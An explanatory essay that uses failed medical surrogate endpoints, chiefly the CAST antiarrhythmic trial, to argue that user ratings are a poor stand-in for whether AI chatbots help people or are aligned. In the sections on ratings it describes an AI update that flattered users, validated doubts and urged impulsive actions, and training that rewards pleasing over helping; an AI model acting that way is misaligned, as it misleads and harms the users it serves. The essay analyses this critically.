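# Failed surrogate endpoints in medicine as a warning for AI satisfaction metrics

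## What surrogate endpoints and user ratings measure

The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that two drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors also raised their death rate. The reduction in irregular heartbeats was a surrogate endpoint (or surrogate), a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters because they can get it sooner or more cheaply. Companies that build AI systems similarly have no quick way to observe whether a new version of a chatbot is good for the people who use it, so they look at whether people like it.

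### Surrogates, true outcomes and trials

In medicine the outcome that matters is how patients feel, how they function and how long they live. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines a surrogate as a substitute for a direct measure of any of these. Names for the outcome that a surrogate stands in for include clinical endpoint, target outcome and, most plainly, true outcome.

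Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate endpoint. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) points out that lowering high blood pressure doesn't help a person move better or enjoy life more at the time. The benefit is a lower risk of stroke or heart attack years later.

Some measures are harder to classify. People with heart disease care about how often they have chest pain, so its frequency looks like a true outcome, but a trial can also use it as a stand-in for deaths. Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, in *A framework for the definition and interpretation* (2023), asked patients, clinicians, regulators and others to classify such measures and got no consensus. Patients, and the experts who advise health systems on which treatments are worth paying for, seemed more willing than clinicians and regulators to call them surrogates. Whether a measure is a surrogate therefore depends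 on how a particular trial uses it.

Researchers test a drug with a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the drug or to a placebo or an older treatment. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, severity of illness and characteristics nobody recorded. If the groups then fare differently, the cause is either the drug or chance, and a bigger trial reduces the role of chance. The average difference between the groups is the treatment effect. For events such as deaths, researchers often express it as a relative risk, the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group. A relative risk of 1 means the drug made no difference. In CAST, 7.7% of the patients on the two drugs died, against 3.0% on placebo, for a relative risk of 2.5.

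A trial estimates a drug's effect separately for each outcome it records, so the effect on the surrogate can differ from the effect on the true outcome in the same trial.

### Why researchers use surrogates

Trials use surrogate endpoints mainly because deaths and strokes are rare over the length of a trial, so measuring a drug's effect on them takes many patients. A common rule of thumb puts the number of patients needed in each group at about 16 × s² / d², where d is the difference the trial hopes to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. If a drug cuts the share of patients who die during the trial from 2% to 1.5%, a trial needs roughly 11,000 patients per group to detect the difference. If the same drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, among patients whose pressures have a standard deviation of 15, a trial that measures blood pressure needs about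 144 per group.

The other reason to use a surrogate endpoint is to save time. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) looked at patients who took drugs after surgery for an early form of breast cancer. After about 72 months, the cancer had returned or the patient had died in 20% of cases. It took about 156 months for 20% of patients to die. A trial that counts recurrences along with deaths can therefore finish in about half the time. The saving can be smaller. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* cites an analysis of cancer trials in which measuring the time until the disease progressed, instead of survival, saved a median of about 11 months.

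Surrogate endpoints can also save money by shortening trials. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster drug trials, estimates that each extra year of a trial can cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars. It cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers drew 112% more private research money than solid tumours. The regulator nearly always accepts quick surrogates for blood cancers, but accepts them only about half the time for solid tumours.

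Surrogate endpoints are common. The FDA approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of trials that use one as their main outcome at 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and the definition used.

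The evidence for these surrogates varies widely. For blood pressure, Manyara and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which treatments that lowered pressure more also cut strokes, heart failure and deaths more. The evidence for tumour shrinkage is weaker. Doctors can see shrinkage on a scan long before they can count deaths, and patients whose tumours shrink do live longer than patients whose tumours don't. But *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) describes a review of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors (cancer drugs that release the immune system's brakes) in which the drugs' effects on shrinkage and on survival had a correlation of only 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89).

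### Predictors, causes and valid surrogates

Both facts about tumours can be true at once because "this marker predicts survival" can mean quite different things.

Saying that a marker tracks an outcome can mean that patients with a better reading tend to do better. The Working Group's glossary calls such a marker "prognostic", and uses "predictive" for a marker that identifies who will respond to a particular treatment. Statisticians call the prognostic property individual-level validity, and good patient records can establish it without a trial. It tells you little about what happens when somebody changes the marker on purpose. For example, grey hair is prognostic for death within ten years, but dyeing it has no effect on survival.

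It can also mean that the marker lies on the causal path to the outcome, which is a much stronger claim. High blood pressure damages arteries and damaged arteries lead to strokes, so lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. But a drug can also affect the outcome through other causal paths. The FDA warns that some therapies have improved a surrogate that trials had validated in one setting and then proved useless or harmful in another, usually because of effects the surrogate doesn't capture.

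Only trial-level validity justifies measuring a surrogate marker instead of the true outcome in a trial. It means that the change a treatment makes in the marker predicts the change it makes in the outcome. Establishing it requires a set of randomised trials that measured both, to check whether the treatments that changed the marker more also changed the outcome more.

Buyse and colleagues have a case where the claims come apart. Some women with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon then finds no cancer left, a result known as a pathological complete response. Across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response went on to relapse, progress or die at 44% of the rate of the others. As a prognostic marker that is excellent. The same 12 trials gave almost no trial-level validity. The R² was 0.03, meaning that a treatment's effect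 on complete responses accounted for about 3% of the variation, from trial to trial, in its effect on relapses and deaths. (The confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.25, so even the optimistic end is poor.)

Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why a marker can predict outcomes well among patients but poorly across trials. The simplest is that some tumours are less dangerous than others, which makes them both easier to clear with drugs and less likely to come back. Because the nature of the tumour produces both results, a drug that clears more tumours hasn't necessarily changed anyone's prospects. Critics objected that the analysis covered only 12 trials, mixed several subtypes of the disease and compared very different treatments. Those are fair complaints about the 0.03, but some people wrongly argued as if they made the 44% trial-level evidence.

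If treatment effects on a marker and on survival move together across many trials, the marker is useful for forecasting the next trial, but Buyse and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the marker is on the causal path. The forecast also depends on how closely the next treatment resembles the earlier ones. DeMets and colleagues stress that a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another, or even for another drug in the same class. This limit applies to blood pressure too. Manyara and colleagues consider a trial of renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by disabling nerves around the kidneys, and conclude that the 123 drug trials don't settle whether the procedure prevents heart attacks and deaths.

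Many surrogates used in medicine have not been shown to meet this standard. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published pooled analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Of the other 15, only 3 showed consistently strong links.

### How developers collect and use ratings

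User ratings are the signals of approval that people give while using an AI system. The most familiar is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply. In a side-by-side comparison, the user picks the better of two replies to the same request. Developers can also infer approval from how much people use the system and from retention, the share of users who come back after a week or a month.

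OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses such signals. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs it through fixed sets of test questions, has in-house experts talk to it at length, and checks its safety. If the model still looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

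An A/B test is a randomised trial. Chance decides which users get the new version of a product and which keep the old one, the new version is the treatment, and the difference in ratings is the treatment effect. This is about the best way to find out whether a change makes people like the product more. But if the test records only approval, it can't show how the change affects anything else.

One way developers use the ratings is to decide whether to release an update, and good ratings can outweigh other concerns. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model because trial users liked it, despite some testers' unease. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

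Thumbs votes are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them with reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and whether users like it. Thumbs votes can supply that last signal. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

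A rating is more likely to mislead when developers use it in training than when they use it to decide which model to release. In a release decision, the developer compares a few finished candidates, and the rating works much like a surrogate in a drug trial. In training, the rating helps shape the model itself, because the process repeatedly reinforces whatever raises the score, including anything that pleases users without helping them. This danger is usually called Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Drug companies also choose compounds by their effect on surrogates, but a drug's composition doesn't change in response to each patient's reading.

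### What the ratings stand in for

The true outcome for an AI system is harder to define than death. It consists of whether the system is good for its users and how well it is aligned, meaning the degree to which it does what its developers and users would want on reflection, including when nobody is checking. The definition says "on reflection" because a user may like an answer today and regret following it next month. It also covers conduct when nobody is checking, which no user is in a position to rate.

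Sycophancy is the most obvious way for approval to diverge from alignment. It is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users may well give such responses a thumbs-up.

Satisfaction is part of what these products are for, so user ratings partly measure the true outcome directly. Similarly, the Working Group counts a patient's own report of pain as a measure of a clinical outcome, not a surrogate for one. A thumbs-up is decent evidence that the user liked the reply at that moment, and if that is all a developer wants to know, there is nothing to validate. The rating becomes a surrogate when the developer takes it as a sign that the model is better for people or better aligned. In the same way, chest pain is a clinical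 outcome in itself but becomes a surrogate when it is used to stand in for another outcome.

To know when a rise in user ratings can be read as a rise in alignment, a developer needs a record of many changes to the model, with each change's effects on ratings and on alignment measured separately. OpenAI's observation that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong" is probably true, but it is about individual replies, just as the claim that patients with a complete response live longer is about individual patients. It doesn't show whether a change to the model that raises ratings also improves alignment.

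## The CAST trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats

### The case for the drugs

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, often without noticing them. By the 1980s, researchers had shown that survivors with many extra beats were unusually likely to die suddenly from an electrical disturbance that stops the heart from pumping. Maloney (1989) notes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that extra beats predicted death independently of how well the heart still pumped, so the link didn't just reflect how much damage the heart attack had done.

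Encainide and flecainide, sold as Enkaid and Tambocor, suppressed extra heartbeats. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the cardiologist Michael Lauer recalls that doctors reasoned the drugs should therefore prevent sudden death, since extra beats meant a higher risk of it. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, the FDA approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in December 1986, both for life-threatening disturbances of rhythm (arrhythmias) and for milder ones that caused symptoms. The FDA's outside advisers voted 8 to 0 in favor of a similar drug, indecainide, even for benign extra beats. Lauer writes that many doctors thought it would be unethical to give heart attack patients a placebo instead of the drugs.

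The evidence that such drugs saved lives was much weaker than this confidence suggests. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* cites a 1983 review of the existing trials that found no reduction in deaths. It adds that some trials with signs that the drugs were lethal were never published, for commercial reasons. Beta-blockers were the exception and did reduce deaths after a heart attack, but they have many effects besides steadying the heart's rhythm.

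*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, lists the ways believers in the treatment could explain away the disappointing trials. Most of the trials were small and hadn't selected patients with frequent extra beats. They may also have used the wrong drugs or doses, and patients may have stopped taking their pills. These objections were reasonable, and a better trial could answer all of them.

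The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, started with a pilot study. According to CDEK, a drug-trial database at Washington University in St. Louis, the pilot randomly assigned 502 patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine (then called ethmozine), imipramine or a placebo, and followed each for a year. The institute wanted to know whether it could recruit such patients, whether doctors could adjust the doses until the extra beats stopped, and whether patients would keep taking the drugs. All of this went well enough for the institute to fund a full trial.

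With about 100 patients per group, the pilot was too small to show whether the drugs affected the death rate. CAST later found that they raised it from 3.5% to 8.3%, and by the usual rule of thumb a trial needs about 390 patients per group to detect even a rise that large.

According to Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, drug companies' earlier experience with encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients but gave no indication of the danger that CAST found in about 700 patients on the drugs.

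### How CAST selected its patients

CAST began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients. To be eligible, patients needed a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, at least six extra beats an hour on a portable heart monitor, and mild or no symptoms, so the trial excluded anyone whose arrhythmia had made them faint. If the heart attack was more than 90 days old, the heart also had to be pumping weakly. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the average patient was 61, and 18% were women.

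Before assigning anyone to a group, doctors openly gave each patient one or more of the drugs and monitored the heart again. Patients went on to the main trial only if a drug cut their extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this first phase and 1,727 (75%) had passed. Each of these patients then received, at random, either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo included 1,455 of them, and the comparison of moricizine with placebo included the other 272.

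Trial designers call this enrichment, which means choosing in advance the people most likely to respond to a treatment. It dealt with the old objections, because every patient had frequent extra beats and a drug and dose that suppressed them. If suppressing extra beats could save lives, it should have done so in these patients.

Because of enrichment, every patient in the drug group had already had fewer extra beats on the drug, as recorded by a monitor. If more of them died than in the placebo group, the explanation could not be that the drug had failed to reduce extra beats. CAST therefore tested the surrogate itself as well as two particular drugs. A comparable chatbot experiment would first find users who rated a new version higher than the old one, then give the new version to a randomly chosen half of them and measure how everyone fared.

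### The deaths in CAST

In April 1989 the independent data monitoring board found far more deaths among patients on encainide and flecainide than among those on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. J. Thomas Bigger, who chaired the trial's steering committee, told reporters he was "truly stunned and shocked", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*. The moricizine part of the trial continued because that drug seemed to be doing no harm.

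Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) published the final results for the two drugs two years later, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. The results covered 1,498 patients, followed for an average of 10 months. Of the 755 patients on a drug, 63 (8.3%) died, compared with 26 (3.5%) of the 743 on placebo. The relative risk was about 2.4, slightly below the 2.5 in the preliminary report. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* gives a confidence interval of 1.59 to 3.57, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

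| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but arrhythmia accounted for 27 of the 37 extra deaths. Deaths from other heart causes also rose. Most of these followed a new heart attack that caused shock, in which the heart is too weak to supply the body with enough blood. There were 11 such deaths on the drugs and 3 on placebo.

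Echt and colleagues found no difference between the drug and placebo groups in the rates of nonfatal events, including dangerous runs of rapid beats, fainting, heart failure, chest pain, new heart attacks, and the need for a pacemaker or for surgery to restore blood flow. A doctor watching closely for side effects would therefore have seen about as many warning signs in patients on placebo as in patients on the drugs.

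### Why the drugs killed

Echt and colleagues wrote that the mechanisms behind the extra deaths "remain unknown". Doctors already knew that arrhythmia drugs sometimes cause new arrhythmias. If the danger came mainly from starting the drug, most of the extra deaths would have occurred in the first days or weeks, but Pratt and Moye point out that they occurred throughout the trial. That suggests the drugs stayed dangerous for as long as patients took them.

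The type of heart attack may help explain the harm. *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide* (Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues, 1991) compared patients whose heart attack had left a mark called a Q wave on their electrocardiogram with patients whose heart attack had not. Among those whose heart attack was no longer recent, the drugs raised the rate of death and cardiac arrest much more steeply in patients without a Q wave. Heart attacks without a Q wave tend to leave more living muscle in the damaged area, and that muscle can lose its blood supply again.

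This fits Maloney's 1989 suggestion that such a drug might make a fatal rhythm more likely while part of the heart is short of blood. It would also explain why the drug could look harmless on a monitor for months. Pratt and Moye also review evidence that encainide and flecainide weaken the heart's contractions, which could account for the deaths from shock. In the main results, new heart attacks were equally common in both groups but killed more patients on the drugs, so the drugs may have made heart attacks deadlier. These explanations are plausible, but much of the evidence comes from searching the results afterwards for patterns, and few patients died from shock.

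Beta-blockers also weaken the case for using extra beats as a surrogate. They save lives after a heart attack, but Maloney says this is apparently unrelated to any effect on extra beats. So measuring extra beats did not reveal the harm of two drugs, and extra beats may also have had little to do with the benefit of the drugs that worked.

### Moricizine and CAST-II

When the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide, Bigger said that "there was no concern" about moricizine. They continued the trial with moricizine alone and renamed it CAST-II. Greene, Roden and colleagues (1992) explain in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the investigators also changed the rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. Patients now had to join between 4 and 90 days after their heart attack and have hearts that pumped weakly, and doctors could give higher doses.

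The most important change in CAST-II turned out to be at the start of treatment. In CAST, doctors had openly given everyone a drug in the first phase. CAST-II made the first two weeks a separate randomised trial with 1,325 patients. During those 14 days, 17 of the 665 patients on moricizine (2.6%) died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of the 660 who got a placebo or no treatment (0.5%). The numbers are small, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, but the investigators stopped the trial in August 1991.

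The investigators also thought they were unlikely to find a long-term benefit. Among patients in the longer phase, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.40). The investigators estimated that finishing the trial would give them less than an 8% chance of finding that the drug improved survival.

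CAST-II also exposed a weakness in the original design. Every patient in CAST had taken a drug before randomisation, so the randomised comparison excluded any deaths in that first phase. If encainide or flecainide killed some patients in their first days, as moricizine did, the relative risk of 2.4 does not include those deaths. Enrichment, which means randomising only patients who respond to a drug, is a good way to test whether a surrogate works in those patients, but it can hide harm that occurs while doctors are finding out who responds.

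### Why doctors couldn't see the harm

Individual doctors treated too few patients to notice the extra deaths. A cardiologist with 20 patients like those in CAST on one of the drugs could expect one or two of them to die over ten months. Without the drug, the expected number would have been a little under one. These patients had damaged hearts, so a death would not have been surprising.

Death rates among earlier patients were also a poor guide to the drugs' effect. According to the registry entry, about 8% to 15% of people who recover from a heart attack die within the following year. In CAST, 10% of patients on the three drugs had died after one year, which is within that range. Capone, Pawitan and colleagues (1991), in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, put the one-year death rate on placebo at 3.9%, which was low by the standards of earlier studies. According to Pratt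 and Moye, the placebo patients died of arrhythmia about as rarely as patients in earlier trials who had no extra beats. Without a placebo group, nobody could have known how well these patients would do if doctors left their extra beats untreated.

The companies' records had the same problem. The safety review *Encainide* describes a later search of the Bristol-Myers database for patients similar to those in CAST. Among those with a past heart attack, the one-year rate of sudden death or cardiac arrest was 10.2%. That is much higher than the rate in CAST's placebo group, but without a comparison, it could easily be attributed to heart disease.

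Doctors could also compare patients whose extra beats disappeared on a drug with patients whose extra beats didn't, but that comparison misleadingly made the drugs look good. The CAST investigators later compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group had a relative risk of 0.59 for death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia. Differences in age, medical history and heart function explained only part of this, since the relative risk was still 0.66 after adjusting for them.

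People who responded well to the drugs lived longer than people who didn't, even though encainide and flecainide more than doubled the death rate in the trial. This can happen because an easily suppressed arrhythmia is a sign of a healthier heart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug suppresses extra beats in 150 of a clinic's 200 patients. Without the drug, 3% of these responders would die within a year, and the drug raises this to 7%. The other 50 patients have sicker hearts, and 12% of them die. The clinic's doctors see that responders die less often than non-responders and conclude that suppressing extra beats saves lives, when the drug has killed six of their patients.

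Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with better values of the surrogate have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because they would show the same misleading difference. CAST avoided this problem by comparing responders on a drug with responders on placebo. Similarly, if a chatbot's happiest users are also doing best in life, they might have done just as well, or better, with a different version.

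### Deaths outside the trial

The number of people encainide and flecainide killed in ordinary practice is far less certain. In April 1989, FDA officials estimated that about 200,000 people were taking one of the two drugs, and believed that most of them had arrhythmias that weren't life-threatening.

Marketing had encouraged this kind of use. Pink Sheet reports that before encainide's launch in 1987, an FDA medical officer called the company's sales material "totally unbalanced and unacceptable". Bristol-Myers ran the campaign largely unchanged. The FDA's position was awkward because it had approved the drug for some milder arrhythmias.

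Published estimates of the deaths vary widely. At the congressional hearing where the FDA's documents came out, the subcommittee's chairman cited a figure of up to 3,000 deaths among patients whose arrhythmias weren't life-threatening. It came from an informal survey of cardiologists, who, for the reasons above, couldn't have known the number. Thomas Moore claimed in his book *Deadly Medicine* that drugs for arrhythmia killed more than 50,000 people in two years. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year, which would be more than the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War.

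CAST's results allow a rough check of the survey's figure of 3,000 deaths a year. The drugs caused 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients over ten months, or about 5.8 per 100 over a year. If all 200,000 users had faced the same added risk, the drugs would have killed about 11,600 of them each year. The real number was probably lower, because many users were healthier than the patients in CAST, all of whom had survived a heart attack within the previous two years. In the encainide safety review, 301 patients whose arrhythmias started above the ventricles died slightly less often than comparable members of the public. If only about one user in four had the same added risk as a CAST patient, the drugs would still have caused 3,000 deaths a year, so the survey's figure is plausible even though its method was poor.

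By the same arithmetic, the two drugs alone could hardly have killed 50,000 people in two years. But Moore's claim was about arrhythmia drugs in general, and the class that includes encainide and flecainide never had more than 20% of the market. His total therefore assumes that older drugs also killed people, and CAST didn't test those. That is plausible, since Lauer writes that most of the further trials over the next few years also found that arrhythmia drugs raised the risk of death.

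Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*, tested Moore's claim against national death rates. They fitted a straight line to the rate of death from coronary heart disease from 1982 to 1991 and found no rise above that line while the new drugs were popular. The rate fell from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales were near their peak, and to 103 in 1990, after CAST had cut sales of the new class by 75%. They concluded that their data easily ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

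That is convincing for 25,000 deaths but less so for 6,000. The country had about 500,000 deaths a year from heart attacks, so 25,000 more would have raised the death rate by about 5%, enough to cancel a normal year's decline. An extra 6,000 would have raised it by little more than 1%. The rates that Anderson and colleagues report for 1987 and 1988 are already about 2% below a straight line drawn from 1985 to 1990, so a 1% change would be hard to detect, and the effect of 3,000 deaths would be invisible.

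The method has a bigger problem. Anderson and colleagues' own sales figures show that the new drugs didn't expand the market, so many of the patients who took them would otherwise have taken an older drug for arrhythmia. If the older drugs were about as dangerous, switching between them would not have changed the national death rate, however many people the drugs were killing. The lack of a bump in the death rate is therefore good evidence against a sudden wave of deaths after 1986, but weak evidence against a steady toll that began years earlier.

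An estimate of a few thousand deaths a year from encainide and flecainide at the height of their use is consistent with both CAST and the national figures. But it depends on a guess about how many users resembled the patients in CAST, and it could be two or three times too high or too low.

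## How a drug can improve a marker and harm the patient

CAST proved that encainide and flecainide killed patients, but it didn't show how. By the mid-1990s, trials in heart failure, AIDS, osteoporosis and cancer had also found drugs that improved a marker without helping patients, and some of these drugs did harm. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew four diagrams of what could have gone wrong.

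In each diagram, arrows show how the disease leads to the true outcome. Three of the four diagrams also have an arrow showing where the drug intervenes. A marker is an ideal surrogate if the disease harms patients only through the marker and the drug affects patients only by changing it. Each diagram shows one way a marker can fall short of this ideal.

A drug's relative risk of death is roughly the relative risk from its effect on the marker multiplied by the relative risk from its other effects. Suppose that lowering some marker cuts deaths by 20%, a relative risk of 0.8, and that the same drug strains the heart, which raises deaths by 50%, a relative risk of 1.5. The overall relative risk is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so 20% more patients die. A trial that measures only the marker can at best estimate the 0.8. If changing the marker doesn't prevent deaths at all, that factor is 1, and the drug has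 no benefit to offset its harms.

If a marker plays no causal role in a disease, a drug can improve the marker without helping the patient. A drug that kills patients must also do harm by some other route.

Fleming and DeMets offered their explanations of particular failures as speculation, because nobody fully understood the diseases or the drugs. Many of the failures fit more than one of their diagrams.

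### The marker is not on the causal path

A disease can change a marker and harm the patient through separate mechanisms, so the marker predicts the patient's outcome but changing it doesn't help. The Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) summarises a talk in which Fleming gave the example of pregnant women with HIV. The virus destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and women with fewer of them are much more likely to pass the virus to their babies. According to Fleming, raising a mother's CD4 count late in pregnancy with the drug interleukin-2 has no effect on transmission, because the count isn't part of how the baby becomes infected.

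One example comes from a large trial of a cholesterol drug. Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). People with more LDL cholesterol tend to have more heart disease, and people with more HDL cholesterol tend to have less. Drug companies tried to lower LDL cholesterol and raise HDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into particles such as LDL.

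Genetic and animal studies, as well as correlations in patient records, supported the case for these drugs. According to *Unravelling HDL*, people who inherit gene variants that make CETP less active have higher HDL, lower LDL and less heart disease. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that blocking CETP prevented artery disease in rabbits. But the gene variants change HDL and LDL together, so they can't show which of the two matters.

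*HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports that dalcetrapib, a fairly weak CETP blocker, raised HDL by 31% to 40%, didn't change LDL and had no benefit for cardiovascular outcomes. It didn't raise blood pressure either, so there was no obvious harm to cancel out a benefit. This is good evidence that raising HDL by a third does little or nothing by itself, but it doesn't settle whether HDL particles protect the heart in some way that the amount of cholesterol in them doesn't measure.

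Markers that aren't on the causal path can still be useful for diagnosis. Fleming's example is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that doctors use to detect prostate cancer. But a drug can make such a marker misleading by changing it or the way doctors measure it. Fleming and DeMets worried about this problem in a trial then under way, which tested whether finasteride prevents prostate cancer. The trial counted men whose biopsies showed cancer within seven years, so it needed about a third as many participants as a trial that counted men who developed symptoms or died.

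Finasteride affects PSA, and PSA results influence which men get a biopsy. The drug also shrinks the prostate and alters its texture, which could change how often a biopsy gives a false positive. Even if the biopsies were accurate, the drug could have reduced the number of positive results without preventing any deaths, because about 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, but fewer than 3% of men die of the disease.

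### The drug acts on only one of several paths

Sometimes the marker is on the path from disease to death, but the disease also kills in other ways that the drug doesn't affect. The benefit is then smaller than expected from the marker, and may be too small to matter.

The Concorde trial tested zidovudine, an early HIV drug, on 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms. It randomly assigned them to start the drug immediately or wait until symptoms appeared. May and Gillen (2018), in *Introduction to Clinical Trials*, report that after three months the average CD4 count had risen by 20 cells in the immediate group and fallen by 10 in the deferred group. The gap was about the same at nine months. Over three years, 175 people in the immediate group and 171 in the deferred group died or progressed to AIDS or a related condition. There were 95 deaths in the immediate group and 76 in the deferred group.

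Concorde shows that higher CD4 counts did these patients no measurable good, though it doesn't show that early treatment was harmful, since chance could easily produce a difference of 19 deaths in a trial of this size (by a rough calculation, p is about 0.14). It is less clear why the higher counts didn't help. HIV may kill by routes that the CD4 count doesn't reflect, or the drug's side effects may have offset a benefit. The gain of some 30 cells may also have been too small or too brief. Fleming and DeMets point out that this can happen even when the marker is on the only path to the outcome. May and Gillen diagram the effects of the HIV drugs in three different ways in their teaching slides, and all three fit the results.

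Another HIV trial compared didanosine and zalcitabine in 467 patients who couldn't tolerate zidovudine. DeMets reports in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that after two months CD4 counts were about 20 cells better on didanosine. But 43% of patients on didanosine died, against 35% on zalcitabine (p = 0.07). Doctors choosing by CD4 count would probably have picked the wrong drug, or at best one that was no better.

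Fleming and DeMets also describe a review of 16 large AIDS trials. Drugs significantly improved CD4 counts in 7 of the 8 trials in which they delayed AIDS or death, and in 6 of the 8 in which they didn't. So treatment delayed AIDS or death in 7 of the 13 trials in which it raised CD4 counts (54%), compared with 8 of all 16 trials (50%). CD4 counts were almost worthless for judging whether a treatment worked, even though they were a good guide to which patients were in danger.

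In advanced colorectal cancer, the tumour undoubtedly contributes to the patient's death. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of almost 1,400 patients in which adding leucovorin to fluorouracil, a standard chemotherapy drug, raised the share of patients whose tumours shrank by at least half from 11% to 23%. Survival hardly changed, with a relative risk of 0.97. They suggest that this was because few tumours disappeared completely, some responses didn't last, and such toxic treatment probably shortened some lives.

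A marker can also predict one outcome well and another poorly. Doctors monitor diabetes with haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. DeMets describes a trial of 1,441 patients, followed for an average of six years, in which tight control of blood sugar clearly reduced damage to eyesight and the need for laser surgery. But Fleming cites the ACCORD trial, in which aggressive treatment to bring haemoglobin A1c down to normal raised the death rate. Diabetes also damages the heart and large blood vessels, and lowering blood sugar may protect them less than it protects the eyes.

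If that were the whole explanation, aggressive control would have had little effect on deaths. Deaths increased, so something about the treatment was harmful. Dangerously low blood sugar is one possible cause, but the actual cause remains uncertain. Because ACCORD tested a strategy and not a single drug, it is hard to attribute the harm to any one part of the treatment.

Individual diabetes drugs have failed for more specific reasons. Troglitazone could cause serious liver damage, which haemoglobin A1c does not measure, and Fleming notes that it came off the market for this reason. Fleming also notes that rosiglitazone and muraglitazar appeared to raise the risk of heart attack, stroke and death.

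### The drug's benefit bypasses the marker

A drug can also help patients without changing the marker. In that case, researchers who rely on the marker will reject a treatment that works.

This nearly happened with interferon gamma. In chronic granulomatous disease, a child's immune cells swallow bacteria but don't produce the burst of superoxide (a reactive form of oxygen) that normally kills them. These children get repeated infections, many of them life-threatening. Researchers hoped that interferon gamma would make the cells produce more superoxide and kill more bacteria.

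They first planned a short trial that would measure only those two markers. Fleming recalled that one reason was to avoid giving half the children three placebo injections a week for a long period. But they were concerned that the markers might be misleading, so before the trial began they redesigned it to last 12 months and count serious infections. Interferon gamma cut the rate of serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on superoxide production or the killing of bacteria. The researchers would have concluded that the drug didn't work if they had kept to the original plan.

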